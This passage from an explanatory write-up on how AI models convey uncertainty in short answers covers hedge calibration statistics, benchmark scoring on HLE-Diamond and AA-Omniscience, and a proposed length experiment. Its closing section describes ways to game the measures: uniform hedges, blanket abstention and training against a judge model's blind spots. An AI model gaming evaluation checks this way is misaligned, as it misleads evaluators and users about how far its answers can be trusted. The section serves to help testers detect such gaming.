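answers for each hedge. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Checking one hedge against a fixed value, such as 70%, takes about 150 answers if its true rate is 80%.

The total number of questions is much higher because models don't hedge often. Sadi and colleagues' models hedged about one answer in six. At that rate, collecting 290 hedged answers takes about 1,740 questions, and more if the model uses several different hedges.

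Small samples also inflate ECE, because gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. Even if the three hedges in the example had been perfectly calibrated, 100 answers would have produced an average ECE of about 5 points by chance, so the model's 6.5 points is weak evidence of miscalibration. A longer list of hedges increases the inflation because each hedge then has fewer answers.

### Current tests of short answers

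In Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of 2,500 expert-written questions, the model gives an explanation, a short factual answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, so testers can compute calibration error as well as accuracy. People often report only the accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, switched its main index in October to HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists correctness as the only basis for the score.

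Claude Opus 5.5 led the first HLE-Diamond results with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64%. On the knowledge half of the test, they scored 58% and 50%. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). None of these figures measures whether the models sounded less sure of their wrong answers.

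The company's own knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, is closer to everyday short answers. In its prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) quotes, the model is instructed to give "JUST the answer" and told that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and a partly right answer or an abstention scores 0 (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The net score is the average multiplied by 100. Answering therefore raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure.

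When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A year later, after a revision removed the easiest questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. That list predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Models with similar net scores can behave very differently. The company also publishes each model's accuracy and its "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions it didn't answer correctly that it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The breakdown below combines these figures and is approximate because the published numbers are rounded.

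| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Partly right or declined | 37% | 10% |
| Right answers as a share of right and wrong ones | 93% | 76% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but a bare answer from Gemini 4 Carbon was much more likely to be correct. Someone who assumed every bare answer was 90% likely to be correct would have been about right with Gemini and 14 percentage points too confident with Claude. The newer GPT-6.2 models also guess a lot. Artificial Analysis reports hallucination rates of 59% for Astra and 55% for Sol.

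AA-Omniscience tests whether a model declines to answer when it should, but it can't test hedging. A wrong answer loses a point whether or not "probably" comes before it. The benchmark also gives no credit for a coarser answer. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the grader accepts "24.8" and counts "25" as only partly right.

Artificial Analysis counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall index and gives accuracy twice as much weight. How sure a model must be for a guess to raise its expected score therefore depends on the model. If it gets 60% of the questions right and 10% wrong, it must be more than about 65% sure. For a model that gets 30% right and 10% wrong, the threshold is about 44%.

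### A proposed test of length

No existing test seems to isolate how answer length affects how honestly an AI expresses uncertainty. The following design is a proposal that nobody appears to have run.

Researchers would ask one model the same questions with a one-word limit, a one-sentence limit and no limit. They would keep the amount of hidden reasoning the same so that only the visible reply changed. About 1,740 questions would be enough to study the most common hedge if the model hedged one answer in six. The questions should cover several subjects and include some with false premises, where brevity may do more harm.

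Researchers would then need three numbers for each reply. The first is the model's internal confidence, c, which they would estimate by sampling more answers under the same length limit. The second is the confidence that the wording conveys, w. One group of people would read the reply with the answer blanked out and say how sure it sounds. The third is the reader's belief, r. A second group would read the question and the full reply, without looking anything up, and state the chance that the answer is right. Paying these readers according to their Brier scores would encourage them to report what they believe. No reader should see the same question at two lengths.

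With B for the Brier score of each number against the facts, the reader's loss splits exactly:

B(r) = B(c) + [B(w) − B(c)] + [B(r) − B(w)]

B(c) contains the unavoidable uncertainty and the error in the model's estimate. The first bracket is the loss from wording, and the second is the loss from reading. A bracket can be negative if one error happens to correct another.

Suppose a bare "1869" has a 60% chance of being right, the model's internal confidence is 70%, the wording conveys 80% and readers end up 90% sure. The expected Brier scores for those three confidence levels are 0.25, 0.28 and 0.33. The lowest possible expected score is 0.24, at 60% confidence. The model's estimate adds 0.01 to that, the wording adds another 0.03 and readers' interpretation adds another 0.05, for a total of 0.09.

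Comparing the three lengths would show what gets worse as replies get shorter. If B(c) rises as the limit tightens, the model is giving worse answers or judging them less well. If the wording loss rises, the model is dropping hedges or choosing less fitting ones. If the reading loss rises, readers are getting less help from the rest of the reply. Researchers could also show some readers only the first sentence of each unlimited reply, to separate the effect of making the model write briefly from the effect of giving readers less text.

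Ten readers for each of 1,740 questions at three lengths would give 52,200 judgements of r. That would be manageable, since Tao and colleagues collected about as many ratings for their dataset.

### Ways to game the measures

A developer who knows the scoring rule can improve a model's score without making its answers more honest. For example, a model that puts the same hedge on every answer can get a low expected calibration error (ECE) if the hedge matches its average accuracy. Testers should therefore always report resolution too, which measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels.

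A model can lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer. On the older version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have come fourth of the 36 in their original ranking. *Know2Guess* (2026) guards against this by counting unnecessary abstentions separately. Qwen3-8B declined every question it was supposed to decline, but also 36% of those it should have answered. In the proposed test, researchers could ask the model for its best guess after each refusal and report how many of those guesses were right.

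The choice of questions can inflate AUROC. A model might get 90 of 100 easy questions right, but only 20 of 100 obscure ones. If it writes "certainly" on all the easy ones and "possibly" on all the obscure ones, its AUROC is 0.85 overall but 0.5 within each group. These words help someone who asks about everything, but not a historian who asks only about obscure people, so testers should also report AUROC by subject.

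Training against a known judge model is harder to detect, because the trained model may learn phrases that the judge misinterprets. Testers can reduce this risk by using human readers and keeping some questions private. They should also decide what probability each hedge represents before collecting any answers, and measure length in characters so that "almost-certainly-1869" doesn't count as one word.
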